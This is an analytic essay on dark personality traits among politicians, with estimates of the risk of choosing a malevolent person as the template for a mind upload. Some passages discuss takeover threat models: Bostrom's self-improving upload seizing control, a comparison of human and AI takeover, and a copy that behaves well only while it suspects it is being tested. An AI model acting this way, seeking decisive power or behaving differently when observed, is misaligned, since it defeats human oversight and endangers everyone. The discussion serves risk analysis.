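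Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on fearless dominance, followed by John F. Kennedy and Franklin Roosevelt, and William Howard Taft scored lowest. Theodore Roosevelt was only slightly above the average president on impulsive antisociality, and Lilienfeld's team warns against calling someone like him a psychopath. Time's *Psychopathic Traits* (2012) nevertheless described such traits in its headline as something successful presidents share.

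In Scientific American's *Would You Vote for a Psychopath?*, Kevin Dutton, who ranked the professions, describes asking official biographers of historical figures to complete a 56-item version of the PPI-R on their subjects' behalf. Adolf Hitler scored very high. Dutton chose famous people one by one, so their scores can't show how common psychopathy is among politicians. As with the managers, a high total could also come largely from boldness.

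### Expert surveys of election candidates

The political scientist Alessandro Nai has extended this method to living politicians around the world. After each national election, his team emails scholars of that country's politics and asks them to rate two or three leading candidates. For each dark trait, the experts score two statements from 0 to 4, such as that the candidate tends to be callous or insensitive.

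*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used expert ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. On average, 6.3 experts rated each candidate, and the researchers dropped candidates rated by fewer than three. About one in five of the scholars they contacted replied.

One study of 157 candidates compared 14 whom journalists and other observers often describe as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi, with the other 143.

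| Trait (0 to 4) | 14 autocrats | All 143 others | 59 others on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The difference in psychopathy between the autocrats and all the others is about one standard deviation. Nai and Toros report 0.67 standard deviations, but their formula is for groups of equal size. All 14 autocrats were on the right, so the last column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the difference in psychopathy is 0.50 instead of 0.90, and the difference in Machiavellianism is just short of statistical significance.

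Nai and Toros chose the 14 autocrats without looking at the experts' ratings, but the choice and the ratings are hardly independent. An expert who knows that a leader threatens journalists and opponents will probably rate him as callous. The difference in ratings between the autocrats and the other politicians is therefore partly due to the same behavior that leads people to call these leaders autocrats. All 14 had also won real power, whereas the others included many losing candidates. Nai and Toros did not count Marine Le Pen and Geert Wilders as autocrats because neither had gained power nationally.

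Candidates in general scored higher on narcissism than on the other seven traits, and Emmanuel Macron and Silvio Berlusconi both scored above 3.5. Fairly high scores are to be expected, because the questions about narcissism include whether a candidate wants attention, and it would be hard to run for president without wanting it. The experts didn't rate any ordinary citizens, so we can't tell how far these scores are above the public's.

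*Ripping the public apart?* (Nai, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined the ratings of 91 candidates in 40 elections with surveys of about 34,000 voters to test whether dark leaders make voters more hostile to the other side. On average, voters whose preferred party had a darker candidate were no more polarised. Voters who were ideologically close to their party's candidate were more polarised when that candidate had darker traits, while those further away were less polarised. The data can't show whether such leaders make their closest followers hostile or whether hostile voters choose such leaders.

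The candidates in this study averaged 2.8 for narcissism, 2.2 for psychopathy and 2.1 for Machiavellianism. The researchers consider the experts' agreement relatively good, with an average standard deviation of roughly 0.9 to 1 for each statement. But with six experts, that standard deviation gives a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way for one statement on a four-point scale. Averages over many candidates are much more precise than any one candidate's score.

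### Do experts' politics colour their ratings?

The experts in the 2020 study leaned slightly to the left, averaging 4.39 on a ten-point scale. They rated right-wing candidates as more psychopathic, even when autocrats were excluded. The figures in the table imply an average of about 1.9 for left-wing and centrist candidates, compared with 2.55 for those on the right. Either right-wing leaders are more callous, or left-leaning scholars judge them more harshly.

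Ordinary voters judge politicians by party. Smith and colleagues describe four American surveys in which people rated Donald Trump. In one comparison, strong Democrats gave him 6.5 for Machiavellianism and strong Republicans gave him 3.8. But voters don't simply invent the traits of politicians they dislike. In another study, Hillary Clinton's voters put Trump in the 99th percentile for narcissistic personality disorder, and his own voters put him in the 94th.

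Experts may rate politicians more fairly than voters do, but their own politics could still bias the scores. Nai and colleagues checked for this by adjusting the scores for the average politics of each group of experts, and their results on polarisation held up. However, the adjustment would change nothing if every group leaned left by the same amount. The check also concerned only the link between the scores and polarisation, which could survive even if every right-wing candidate's score were half a point too high.

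A better test would compare the ratings that left-wing and right-wing experts gave the same candidate. Each candidate had about six expert raters, most of them left of centre, so this test would need data pooled from many elections.

Nai found, in expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 elections, that candidates with higher psychopathy scores did better at the polls. According to Smith's review, one extra point on the scale went with a 6% higher vote share. Ruthlessness may win votes, but the experts rated the candidates after the election, when they knew who had won, and they may have seen behaviour as ruthless in a winner that they would have called clumsy in a loser.

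### Does a public style stand for a private trait?

Even an unbiased expert mostly sees a politician's speeches, interviews and campaign advertisements. Advisers write some of these, and the politician may act tough because voters like it. Smith and colleagues list this reliance on public and media personas among the main weaknesses of ratings by outsiders.

Nai and Toros defend their scores with two checks. Undergraduates rated selected politicians much as the experts did, and the experts' scores often matched newspaper descriptions. These checks show that the scores capture a politician's reputation, but not necessarily their personality, because students, experts and journalists could all have formed their impressions from the same television appearances.

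Experts seem to see some traits much better than others, judging by how closely they agree. Presidential experts agreed most about grandiose narcissism and fearless dominance, which show in public, and least about Factor 1 and vulnerable narcissism, which concern what a person feels or hides. In Nai's 2025 data, experts differed least over whether a candidate wants attention, which is easy to see on television, and most over whether the candidate uses flattery to succeed, which usually happens in private.

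This matters for choosing a template, because callousness is a greater danger than showing off. How loud a politician is may not show whether they are loyal and considerate to their staff or cruel to them. Former assistants and junior colleagues would probably judge this better than political scientists, but none of these surveys included them.

### What German candidates said about themselves

An alternative is to ask politicians about themselves. For *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) invited all 3,842 candidates they could contact from six German state elections, five in 2021 and one in 2022, to fill in an online form. About 43% took part, and 1,632 remained after the researchers removed those who had rushed through it.

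Standard questionnaires on dark traits are long and rude enough to make a politician give up. The team therefore used a scale of only six statements, designed to capture the dark factor without giving offence. Candidates rated each from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (fully agree). In paraphrase, the statements were:

- I have sometimes accepted a little harm to myself in order to punish someone who deserved it.
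- It is wise to collect information for later use against people.
- Some things should be kept from others to protect one's reputation.
- I insist on the respect that I deserve.
- I want my rivals to fail.
- Anyone who crosses me will regret it.

The average was 2.50, on the side of disagreement. The scores roughly followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.70, which would put about 2% of candidates at an average of 4 or more. About 3% of visitors to the dark factor website score that high, but they answer different statements, so we can't conclude from this that politicians are better than other people.

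Maier and colleagues compare the candidates with German students who filled in the longer dark factor questionnaires. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher, which the researchers take as a sign that the candidates didn't hide much. The comparison is weak, because these six statements are easier to agree with than many on the longer forms. A candidate almost has to want their rivals to fail, and most politicians have good reason to protect their reputation. The candidates also averaged 45 years old, and dark traits tend to decline with age. A fair comparison would need citizens of the same age who answered the same six statements.

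In another of Nai's studies, experts gave top politicians around the world an average of 2.6 for dark traits on a scale from 0 to 4. The candidates rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average converts to 1.5 on the experts' scale. That is more than a full point lower, though the researchers describe the candidates as "somewhat" less dark. Top politicians may really be darker than people who stand for a state parliament. People may also judge themselves more kindly than experts judge them, and differences between the statements used in the two ratings may contribute too.

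Younger, more right-wing and more extreme candidates reported darker traits. After adjusting for ordinary personality traits, the researchers estimate a difference of about 0.3 points between candidates aged 20 and 80. The difference was about half a point between the far left and the far right, and a little under 0.2 between a moderate and an extremist. These effects are modest, and age, sex, ideology and political success together explained about 5% of the variation. Two candidates from the same party could therefore easily differ more than the average candidates of opposing parties.

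Right-wing candidates also rated themselves higher on dark traits, so bias among left-leaning scholars probably doesn't explain the whole difference in the expert ratings. But the self-ratings of moderately left-wing and moderately right-wing candidates differed by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points. The difference in the expert ratings was more than twice as large, so bias may explain part of it, though the two scales don't measure quite the same thing.

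Women scored slightly lower than men, and elected candidates slightly lower than unsuccessful ones, but these differences disappeared after adjustment for ordinary personality traits. Sitting members of parliament scored about the same as challengers. These results don't fit well with Nai's finding that psychopathy wins votes. But a candidate's chances in German state elections depend heavily on the party, and 38% of participants belonged to small parties without seats. Personality may matter more for a national leader who features prominently in the campaign.

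The sample may be missing some of the candidates with the strongest dark traits. Sitting members and candidates from two parties on the right, the CDU and AfD, were less likely to take part. The researchers asked politicians to answer in person but couldn't check whether an assistant had answered instead. A candidate who worried that the answers might leak would also have had a reason to disagree with the statement about collecting information on people.

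A few other studies have asked politicians directly. Smith's review includes a later German study of 2,328 candidates in 12 state elections, and a study of 231 British local politicians who completed the Mach-IV, a Machiavellianism questionnaire. The British politicians who scored higher reported more political manoeuvring, but the people who assessed their performance did not rate them significantly worse.

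### Danish politicians and voters

Danish politicians' self-reports point the other way. Gijs Schumacher and Ingo Zettler published them in 2019, using the six-trait model of personality that includes honesty-humility. Nai and Toros report that the politicians scored higher than voters on that trait, which suggests that they were slightly less dark, if they answered honestly.

Voters are a much better comparison group than students, so in that respect the Danish study is more informative than the German one. But politicians have more practice than voters at appearing sincere. Schumacher and Zettler considered this problem and, according to Maier's team, found that politicians did not flatter themselves more than ordinary citizens do. They also point out that politicians may not be ashamed of being somewhat ruthless, because they may think the job requires it.

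Nai and Toros note that the Danish result does not fit well with their own, in which narcissism had the highest score. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Nai and Toros studied national leaders rated by outsiders, while the Danish politicians rated themselves. Denmark also has little corruption and low average scores for the dark factor, so its politicians may be unusual.

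### Is there a prevalence figure for politicians?

Smith and colleagues searched for English-language studies of dark traits in real politicians, published between 2002 and 2025, and found 40. Half covered only the United States, and nearly half reported results on Donald Trump. Outsiders supplied at least some of the ratings in 32 of the studies, while only seven studies collected answers from politicians themselves. Fifteen of the 40 used either the ratings of presidents or Nai's expert surveys, so there are far fewer independent datasets than papers.

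Sadism has received the least attention. Five of the studies covered it, and together they rated only five people: Hitler, Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong-Il, Trump and Joe Biden. That is too few to estimate how common sadism is among politicians, and three of the five were dictators whom researchers presumably chose for their cruelty.

None of the studies in this section can be used to estimate how common psychopathy is among politicians, because they report average scores, rankings and correlations without a validated cut-off. The review describes no study in which trained raters scored a representative sample of politicians on Hare's checklist. Babiak's study of managers used trained raters and the checklist, but its sample wasn't representative.

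Any percentage for politicians therefore needs a source of its own. Someone who quotes 4% or 21% may have taken the number from Babiak's managers or from the supply professionals, and neither figure describes politicians. Someone could also easily calculate a percentage from an average. The presidents' estimated Factor 1 scores were 0.74 standard deviations above the public's. If their scores followed a normal curve with the same spread as the public's, 22% of them, or about nine presidents, would be above a T score of 65. The same calculation for impulsive antisociality gives 7%, or three presidents. A journalist could report either number as the percentage of presidents who were psychopaths, although no expert had diagnosed any of them.

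## Arguments about whose mind should be uploaded

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how one uploaded mind might take over the world. People could make an upload smarter by running it faster, adding computing power or streamlining its design, and beyond some point it could work out how to improve itself. Each version would then be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload would become far more intelligent than everybody else, and it could use that lead to stop anyone else from uploading. The future would then reflect the preferences of a single egoistical mind, and Bostrom thought such a future could be worse than worthless.

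Bostrom's upload only has to be selfish and determined to keep its lead, not psychopathic or sadistic. Far more people are selfish than psychopathic, so a test for psychopathy would not remove this risk. The scenario depends on sudden improvement, however. If several uploads improved at a similar pace, they could keep one another in check.

### Whom employers would copy

The economist Robin Hanson expects a great many uploads, which he calls ems. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so they have little reason to use anyone but the best. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson put the number of originals at a few hundred.

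Hanson expects ems to be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects them to be conscientious, agreeable, outgoing and emotionally stable, because such people are more productive. Low agreeableness is close to what the dark traits share, so if he is right, the labour market would filter out many callous people without any psychological test.

But selecting for job performance might not screen out the most dangerous people. Roth and Klehe found that poor job performance is linked mainly to the impulsive side of psychopathy, so employers who copied the best performers could still copy someone cold and self-controlled. Hanson expects uploaded minds to act like people who get and keep power today, promoting themselves more and flattering their bosses. He also assumes that the first scans will destroy the brain and that the people scanned will be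 at the peak of their careers. Few successful people would agree to that, and those who did might be terminally ill or have an exceptional belief in their own importance.

A 2016 critique on the economics website Econlib suggests that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics with little personal life, who would serve them without complaint. Such copies would be unlikely to seize power for themselves, but they would probably do what their employer wanted, so the employer's character would matter more than that of the person copied.

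Bostrom and Hanson both considered a future in which uploads arrive before human-level AI. AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation since they wrote, so an upload now seems less likely to gain power by being the first human-level mind on a computer. But people could still decide to entrust power to an upload.

### The argument for screening candidates

Althaus and Baumann applied the psychology of dark traits to this problem in 2020. Their argument has five steps:

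1. People with strong dark traits sometimes gain great power and do enormous harm with it, as Hitler, Stalin and Mao did.
2. The first emulations would probably have great power to shape the world that followed.
3. Advanced technology would remove limits that restrained past tyrants. A dictator who could upload their mind need never die, and with control of advanced AI might face no rivals either.
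4. Clever people can pass today's tests by lying.
5. Whoever makes the first emulations should therefore screen the candidates, using measures that the candidates can't manipulate.

The first step relies on history, and Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. They also think extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than leaders' personalities. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. This suggests that personality matters too, though the later leaders also governed in different circumstances.

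The second step is the most speculative, because it depends on how emulation develops and what else exists by then. Even if it is correct, screening might not work for long. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that competition could change which emulations become common, so dark traits could return.

In a footnote about government, they consider choosing leaders at random. People picked by lottery would be as likely to be malevolent as the rest of the population, which might be an improvement if competition for office favours the ruthless. A good selection procedure could do better. The same reasoning applies to choosing a template for uploading, and a project could combine the two methods by drawing names at random and then testing those people, none of whom would have sought the job.

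### Can anyone make a test that liars fail?

Althaus and Baumann discuss several ways to assess a candidate's personality. Former colleagues and friends could rate the candidate, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Private investigators could check the candidate's past. Psychologists have also tried tests that measure personality through performance on tasks, without telling people what is being measured, but the few that exist seem to have low validity.

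Brain scans might be harder to fool. They could in principle detect pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone watches another person in pain. But researchers would need known cases to develop such a test, and Althaus and Baumann point out that diagnosed psychopaths may differ from those who have avoided detection.

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, told the podcast Big Brains that a little over a hundred imaging studies of psychopathy have found no consistent pattern. Early researchers had high hopes for the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, but a systematic review by Larsen's colleague Philip Deming found no consistent evidence of an abnormality there. Larsen also writes in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* that scientists have presented MRI experiments in a way that lends legitimacy to psychopathy assessments.

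A brain-based test may still be possible, because an emulation project would have a far more detailed picture of the brain than MRI provides. But the extra detail would help only if someone knew which patterns to look for.

Developers could also test the emulated copy instead of the candidate. They could place it in a simulated world, offer it power and watch what it did. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. He also expects any em in an unusual situation to suspect that it is in a simulation and so behave especially well. That would make the test less informative, because an offer of enormous power is unusual, and a callous copy might behave well in case it was being tested. The same suspicion might restrain the copy after it gained real power, but only until it became confident that nobody was testing it.

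Even a good test could do harm. A government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, and a test of inborn traits would penalize people for something they can't change. Althaus and Baumann reply that people already accept intrusive checks for important positions. For top-secret clearance in the United States, for example, investigators may interview an applicant's former spouses, review psychiatric records and give polygraph tests. The unfairness seems easier to accept for uploading than for ordinary jobs, since nobody is entitled to power over everyone else. Errors are a more serious problem, because people who trusted the test too much could wrongly conclude that a dangerous candidate was safe.

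Althaus and Baumann suspect that few people have tried to develop such tests partly because most of us overestimate our ability to judge character. Neville Chamberlain, for example, trusted Hitler for too long. Winston Churchill pitied him for this mistake, but said he didn't think he was making the same one with Stalin.

### Are power-seekers worse than average?

*What is malevolence?*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader argument about anyone who might control transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. It defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being, or to fail to value it. The post argues that the risk would be worth worrying about even if the people in control were no more malevolent than the general population. It adds that they would probably be more malevolent, because people with dark traits seem more eager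 to gain power and may be better at getting and keeping it.

The post puts the prevalence of psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder at about 2% or more each. For psychopathy, it argues for the pooled estimate of 4.5% over the checklist estimate of 1.2%, because the most dangerous people may never be convicted of a crime. But nobody has shown that the questionnaires behind the 4.5% estimate are good at identifying manipulators who have never been caught. The argument would also hold at a lower rate, since even a small chance of giving a sadist unlimited power would be alarming.

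There is stronger evidence that people with dark traits want power than that the traits help them get it. The post cites a 2019 study in which all four traits of the dark tetrad were associated with a stronger desire for power, especially narcissism and psychopathy. The pooled studies of leadership, however, found only small correlations. These traits may help more in unstable times. The post cites the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who argues that revolutions favour ambitious, ruthless leaders who are willing to take risks.

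Which rate of dark traits matters for uploading depends on how the person to be uploaded is chosen. If candidates campaign for the role, or a powerful person uploads themselves, it is the rate among power-seekers. If a project approaches people who never asked for power, their rate could be closer to that of the public.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to a person who seizes power with the help of AI. He argues that humans vary enormously in kindness, and that those willing to take over are more likely to have dark traits. Such a person might be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI.

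The other side also has a good case. Most people show few dark traits, as the British household survey found for psychopathy. In the forum version of his essay, Davidson accepts that an AI might have alien values and do nothing worthwhile with its power, and that this is less likely with a human. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average.

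These arguments are compatible, because a decent person chosen by others might rule much better than an AI with unknown values, while a person who had seized power might rule worse than either. Davidson's point about people who are willing to take over is therefore a stronger reason to distrust anyone who insists on being the person uploaded than to reject uploading.

### Impulsive and controlled psychopathy

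Not all the traits that psychologists group as psychopathy help people gain power. The post calls it somewhat reassuring that callousness tends to go with impulsive and antisocial behaviour, which usually holds people back. It cites a British study that linked the impulsive side of psychopathy to prison, psychiatric admissions and homelessness. Someone who can't keep a job or stay out of prison is unlikely to become a head of government or be chosen for upload.

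However, the correlation is far from perfect. Some callous people have good self-control, and competition for power would remove them less often than the impulsive ones. Those who reached the top could therefore include fewer psychopaths than a count of callous people would suggest, but the psychopaths who remained would be the hardest to detect. Althaus and Baumann add that such people may pretend to have a very different personality. Many dictators, for example, portrayed themselves as selfless visionaries.

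Impulsiveness is also less of an obstacle to gaining power when someone else hands it over. A reckless person might never have built a political career, but their uploaded copy could start with enormous power and take terrible risks with it. An upload project should therefore reject impulsive candidates as well as callous ones, though for different reasons.

A candidate's past success is weak evidence of caution, because some impulsive people succeed. *What is malevolence?* cites research suggesting that certain forms of impulsiveness may be useful in some environments, and a taste for risk can help an entrepreneur or a revolutionary.

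### Does a high score predict harm?

Screening makes sense only if people with high psychopathy scores do more harm. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo tested this in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review, which combines the results of earlier meta-analyses. They found 33 eligible reviews and pooled 17 results from ten of them, covering about 77,000 people. The average correlation between psychopathy and dangerousness was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.34).

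A correlation of this size is useful but leaves a lot of room for error. If psychopathy and dangerousness were both normally distributed, someone in the upper half for psychopathy would have a 59% chance of being in the upper half for dangerousness, compared with 41% for someone in the lower half. Gillespie and colleagues consider psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness in the study of mental disorders.

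The correlation was stronger for questionnaires (0.34) than for clinicians' ratings (0.21). This could be partly because people who admit to callousness on one form also admit to aggression on another. Clinicians' ratings have a similar problem, since the same case file may supply both the psychopathy score and the record of violence. The researchers rated 21 of the 33 reviews as low in quality, but leaving out those reviews' results barely changed the pooled correlation.

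Larsen (2025) is much more sceptical. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, he examined research from 1980 to 2024 and concluded that people diagnosed with psychopathy are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", one that remains attractive although the evidence has failed to support it. In his view, scientists have never documented a clear case of someone who fits the whole description.

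On Big Brains, Larsen illustrated how little the diagnosis predicts with an example of two groups of released offenders, one with high checklist scores and one with lower scores. If everyone who committed another crime within five years put on a red T-shirt, Larsen says, you couldn't tell by looking which group had more red shirts.

This seems too strong if the umbrella review is roughly right. Suppose that half of all released offenders commit another crime, a fifth of all released offenders score above the cut-off for psychopathy, and psychopathy scores correlate with reoffending at 0.21, the average for clinicians' ratings. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 65% of the high scorers would reoffend, compared with 46% of the others. With a hundred people in each group, most observers would notice the difference. But Larsen is right that the groups overlap heavily, since more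 than a third of the high scorers would not reoffend and nearly half of the others would.

Neither side has evidence from a situation much like an upload's. Most of the reviews that Gillespie and colleagues found covered offenders or psychiatric patients, and they usually looked at reoffending and aggression. A powerful upload could do far more damage by deceiving people, rigging institutions or giving cruel orders. Some evidence concerns harm by people in authority, such as the link between Machiavellian leaders and abusive supervision, but it comes from ordinary organisations.

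The review also can't show which part of psychopathy predicts harm, because the earlier meta-analyses didn't report separate results for the checklist's two factors consistently enough for Gillespie's team to compare them. If most of the correlation came from past crime and poor self-control, we could infer little from it about a callous person with neither. Psychopathy also may not cause the violence it correlates with, since some long-term studies suggest that antisocial behaviour comes first and psychopathic traits develop later.

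A high score is probably still a good reason to reject someone as a template. Rejecting a harmless candidate does little damage when there are many others, whereas a person can lose their freedom or their life because of a wrong diagnosis in court. Larsen mainly objects to courts using the diagnosis, and much of that objection doesn't apply here. His criticism matters more for candidates who pass, because if the test predicts harm poorly, a low score is weak evidence that someone is safe.

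### Dark traits and sincere convictions

A long record of idealism may not show that a candidate for uploading is free of dark traits. *What is malevolence?* warns that these traits can coexist with genuine moral beliefs. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he had power. Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons, and at dinner he described the slaughter of animals to put his colleagues off meat. A narcissist may sincerely believe that only they can save the world and that they have every right to crush anyone who disagrees.

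The post gives the example of Amy Carlson, a cult leader who usually believed she was a deity called Mother God. She admitted at least twice that she was an ordinary human, once while crying in front of her followers. The post cites these admissions as evidence that she believed her story the rest of the time, so a lie detector would probably not have caught her.

People without strong dark traits can also do terrible things for a cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It describes fanatics as certain that they are right, inclined to divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willing to use any means. In an earlier essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering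 on wrongdoers, who could include most of humanity.

Fanaticism and dark traits are hard to separate in the historical record, because Hitler, Stalin and Mao are leading examples of both. Althaus and Baumann cite studies in which people with dark traits were more likely to support extremism and political violence, so a test for those traits might also catch some fanatics. It would still miss a kind, honest person who believed that heretics deserve to suffer forever. To find such people, an upload project would also have to ask candidates what they believe, and in particular how they would treat their worst enemies if nobody could stop them.

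## The chance of copying a bad person, worked through with numbers

The chance that a project would copy a bad person depends on how common dark traits are, how the project finds the person, and how well it tests them. The base rates below come from the surveys. Most of the other inputs are assumptions, and are marked as such, because nobody has yet chosen a person to upload.

### A random draw

If a project picks one adult at random, the chance of getting someone with a trait equals the share of adults who have it. That share varies about thirtyfold depending on the trait and the cut-off.

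| What counts as a bad template | Risk in a random draw |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy, 18 or more on the PCL:SV (American sample) | 0.2% |
| Psychopathy, 13 or more on the PCL:SV (British households) | 0.6% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, every counted symptom impairing | 1.0% |
| Psychopathy, pooled checklist studies | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy, all instruments pooled | 4.5% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, one symptom impairing | 6.2% |

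Some people have both psychopathy and narcissism, so the chance that a randomly chosen person has at least one lies between the higher rate and the sum of the two. If 1.2% of people have psychopathy and 6.2% have narcissism, that chance is between 6.2% and 7.4%.

The risk also grows with the number of people copied. If each template has a chance *p* of being bad, the chance of at least one bad template among *n* is

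1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a prevalence of 1.2%, the chance of copying at least one bad person is 11% with ten templates and 97% with 300, roughly the number of originals Hanson expects in his economy of uploads. A project with many templates should expect a few bad ones and plan to contain them.

The examples below start from 1.2% because it is the best-known checklist figure. It is probably higher than the share of people who meet the full criteria and lower than the share who have worrying traits.

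### When the project is likelier to pick someone with the trait

Real projects would not draw names from a hat. If people with the trait are more likely than others to end up as the template, the risk rises above the base rate. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of people with the trait divided by the number without it:

new odds = old odds × advantage

The advantage is the chance that the project picks a given person with the trait, divided by the chance that it picks a given person without it. A rate of 1.2% means odds of 0.012 / 0.988, or 0.01215. A threefold advantage raises the odds to 0.0364. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 3.5%. A tenfold advantage gives odds of 0.1215 and a risk of 10.8%.

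| Base rate | No advantage | Threefold advantage (assumed) | Tenfold advantage (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 10.8% |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 12.4% | 32.0% |
| 6.2% | 6.2% | 16.5% | 39.8% |

How large the advantage would be depends on whether the template volunteers, earns the place by achievement, or controls the project.

### Who volunteers

No study has asked people to volunteer for uploading and measured their dark traits. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) came closest. It gave 1,007 English-speaking adults a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his neurons one by one and copy his mind to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up in the computer. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism or psychopathy approved of his decision more (correlations of 0.18 and 0.15),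 but narcissism made no difference.

The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy before collecting the data, but it weakened when they adjusted for other traits. They then tested Machiavellianism, and that link was more robust. Since they chose it after seeing the first result, somebody should repeat the test on new people. Approving of a scientist's choice is also very different from wanting to make the same choice.

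Still, small correlations can matter at the extremes, as they do among leaders. If willingness to volunteer has the same correlations with these traits as approval does, and the keenest 1% of people volunteer, then by the formula used for leaders, people in the top 1% for psychopathy would be about 2.6 times as common among the volunteers as in the public. People in the top 1% for Machiavellianism would be about three times as common. Three times is a reasonable figure to use for both groups, but it is only a guess.

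Harmless differences between people would also affect who volunteered. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), people who believed in an afterlife or felt that their lives mattered approved of uploading less.

The best evidence on real volunteering comes from *Let’s Go Directly to Jail!*, in which Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the advertisement for the Stanford prison experiment had attracted a particular kind of student. In that 1971 experiment, students played guards and prisoners, and some of the guards became cruel. Carnahan and McFarland placed nearly the same advertisement in college newspapers, offering male students $70 a day for "a psychological study of prison life". Other newspapers carried a version without the words "of prison life".

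The researchers excluded applicants with a history of crime, repeated fighting or mental illness, which left 30 men who had answered the prison advertisement and 61 who had answered the other. The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and a liking for social hierarchy, and lower on empathy and altruism. The differences were modest, at most about two thirds of a point on five-point scales. When other students filled in the same questionnaire while imagining they were applying, their scores did not depend on which advertisement they imagined answering. This suggests that the real applicants had not shaped their answers to suit a prison study.

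Two of the original experimenters, Craig Haney and Philip Zimbardo, criticized the journal version, *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007). McFarland and Carnahan replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009). The 2007 study had only 30 prison volunteers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also can't be used to calculate an advantage for psychopathy, because it compared average scores and didn't count how many people scored above a cut-off.

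Who volunteers for a venture seems to depend a good deal on how it is described. Carnahan and McFarland review earlier research in which thrill-seekers volunteered more than others for studies that sounded exciting, but not for dull ones, and students with more empathy were more likely to volunteer where they would meet people in need. An advertisement for uploading that promised immortality and power could attract quite different people from one that promised long, closely supervised public service. If we assume that the second advertisement would make people with the trait only a third as likely as others to volunteer, the risk would fall from 1.2% to 0.4%.

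Studies of people already in a dangerous job don't show what kinds of people join it. In *The Dark Triad Traits of Firefighters and Risk-Taking at Work*, firefighters with more psychopathy and Machiavellianism took more risks, but such people may be no more common among firefighters than among anyone else.

### Who runs for office

Politics offers prestige as well as risk, and researchers have surveyed far more people about it. In *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland to measure their honesty-humility. Low scores on this trait overlap heavily with the dark triad. The researchers then estimated how likely people at each end of the scale were to have taken each step towards office.

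| Step | Lowest honesty-humility | Highest honesty-humility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought about running | 38% | 13% | 2.9 |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% | 2.2 |
| Someone had asked them to run | 14% | 6% | 2.3 |
| Had run | 21% | 2% | 10.5 |

The last row compares two extremes, so it doesn't support a tenfold advantage in the calculation. The calculation compares people who have the trait with everyone else, and most people are in the middle. Fewer than one respondent in ten said they had run, so those with the lowest honesty-humility were only two or three times as likely as the average respondent to say so.

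Even that may be too high. More people said they had run (773) than said anyone had asked them to (599), and people low in honesty may claim candidacies that never happened. Careless respondents could add to the effect, because someone who ticks boxes at random averages about 4 on the seven-point honesty scale, below the real average of 5.1, and will often tick "yes" to having run. The Danish comparison of politicians with voters also found a difference in the opposite direction.

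Peterson and Palmer (2021), in *The Dark is Rising*, found much stronger effects among 804 Americans recruited through a website for paid online tasks. People at the top of the dark triad scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than people at the bottom to have thought about running for office "many times". But scores on the three dark traits correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.89, compared with 0.32 to 0.53 in the uploading study. Correlations that high suggest that some respondents gave similar answers to every question. If those people also tended to give high answers about running, the effect would look larger than it is.

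### Achievement and control

The project could ignore volunteers and approach people of great achievement. The pooled studies of leadership imply that people with dark traits have anywhere from no advantage to about a threefold advantage in reaching the top 1%, depending on the trait. Selecting on job performance alone could turn this into a disadvantage for people with psychopathic traits, who tend to do their jobs slightly worse. But approaching people doesn't rule out self-promotion. In the five-country survey, people low in honesty-humility were also more likely to say that someone had asked them to run for office, and van de Wardt and colleagues couldn't tell how far these people had put themselves forward first.

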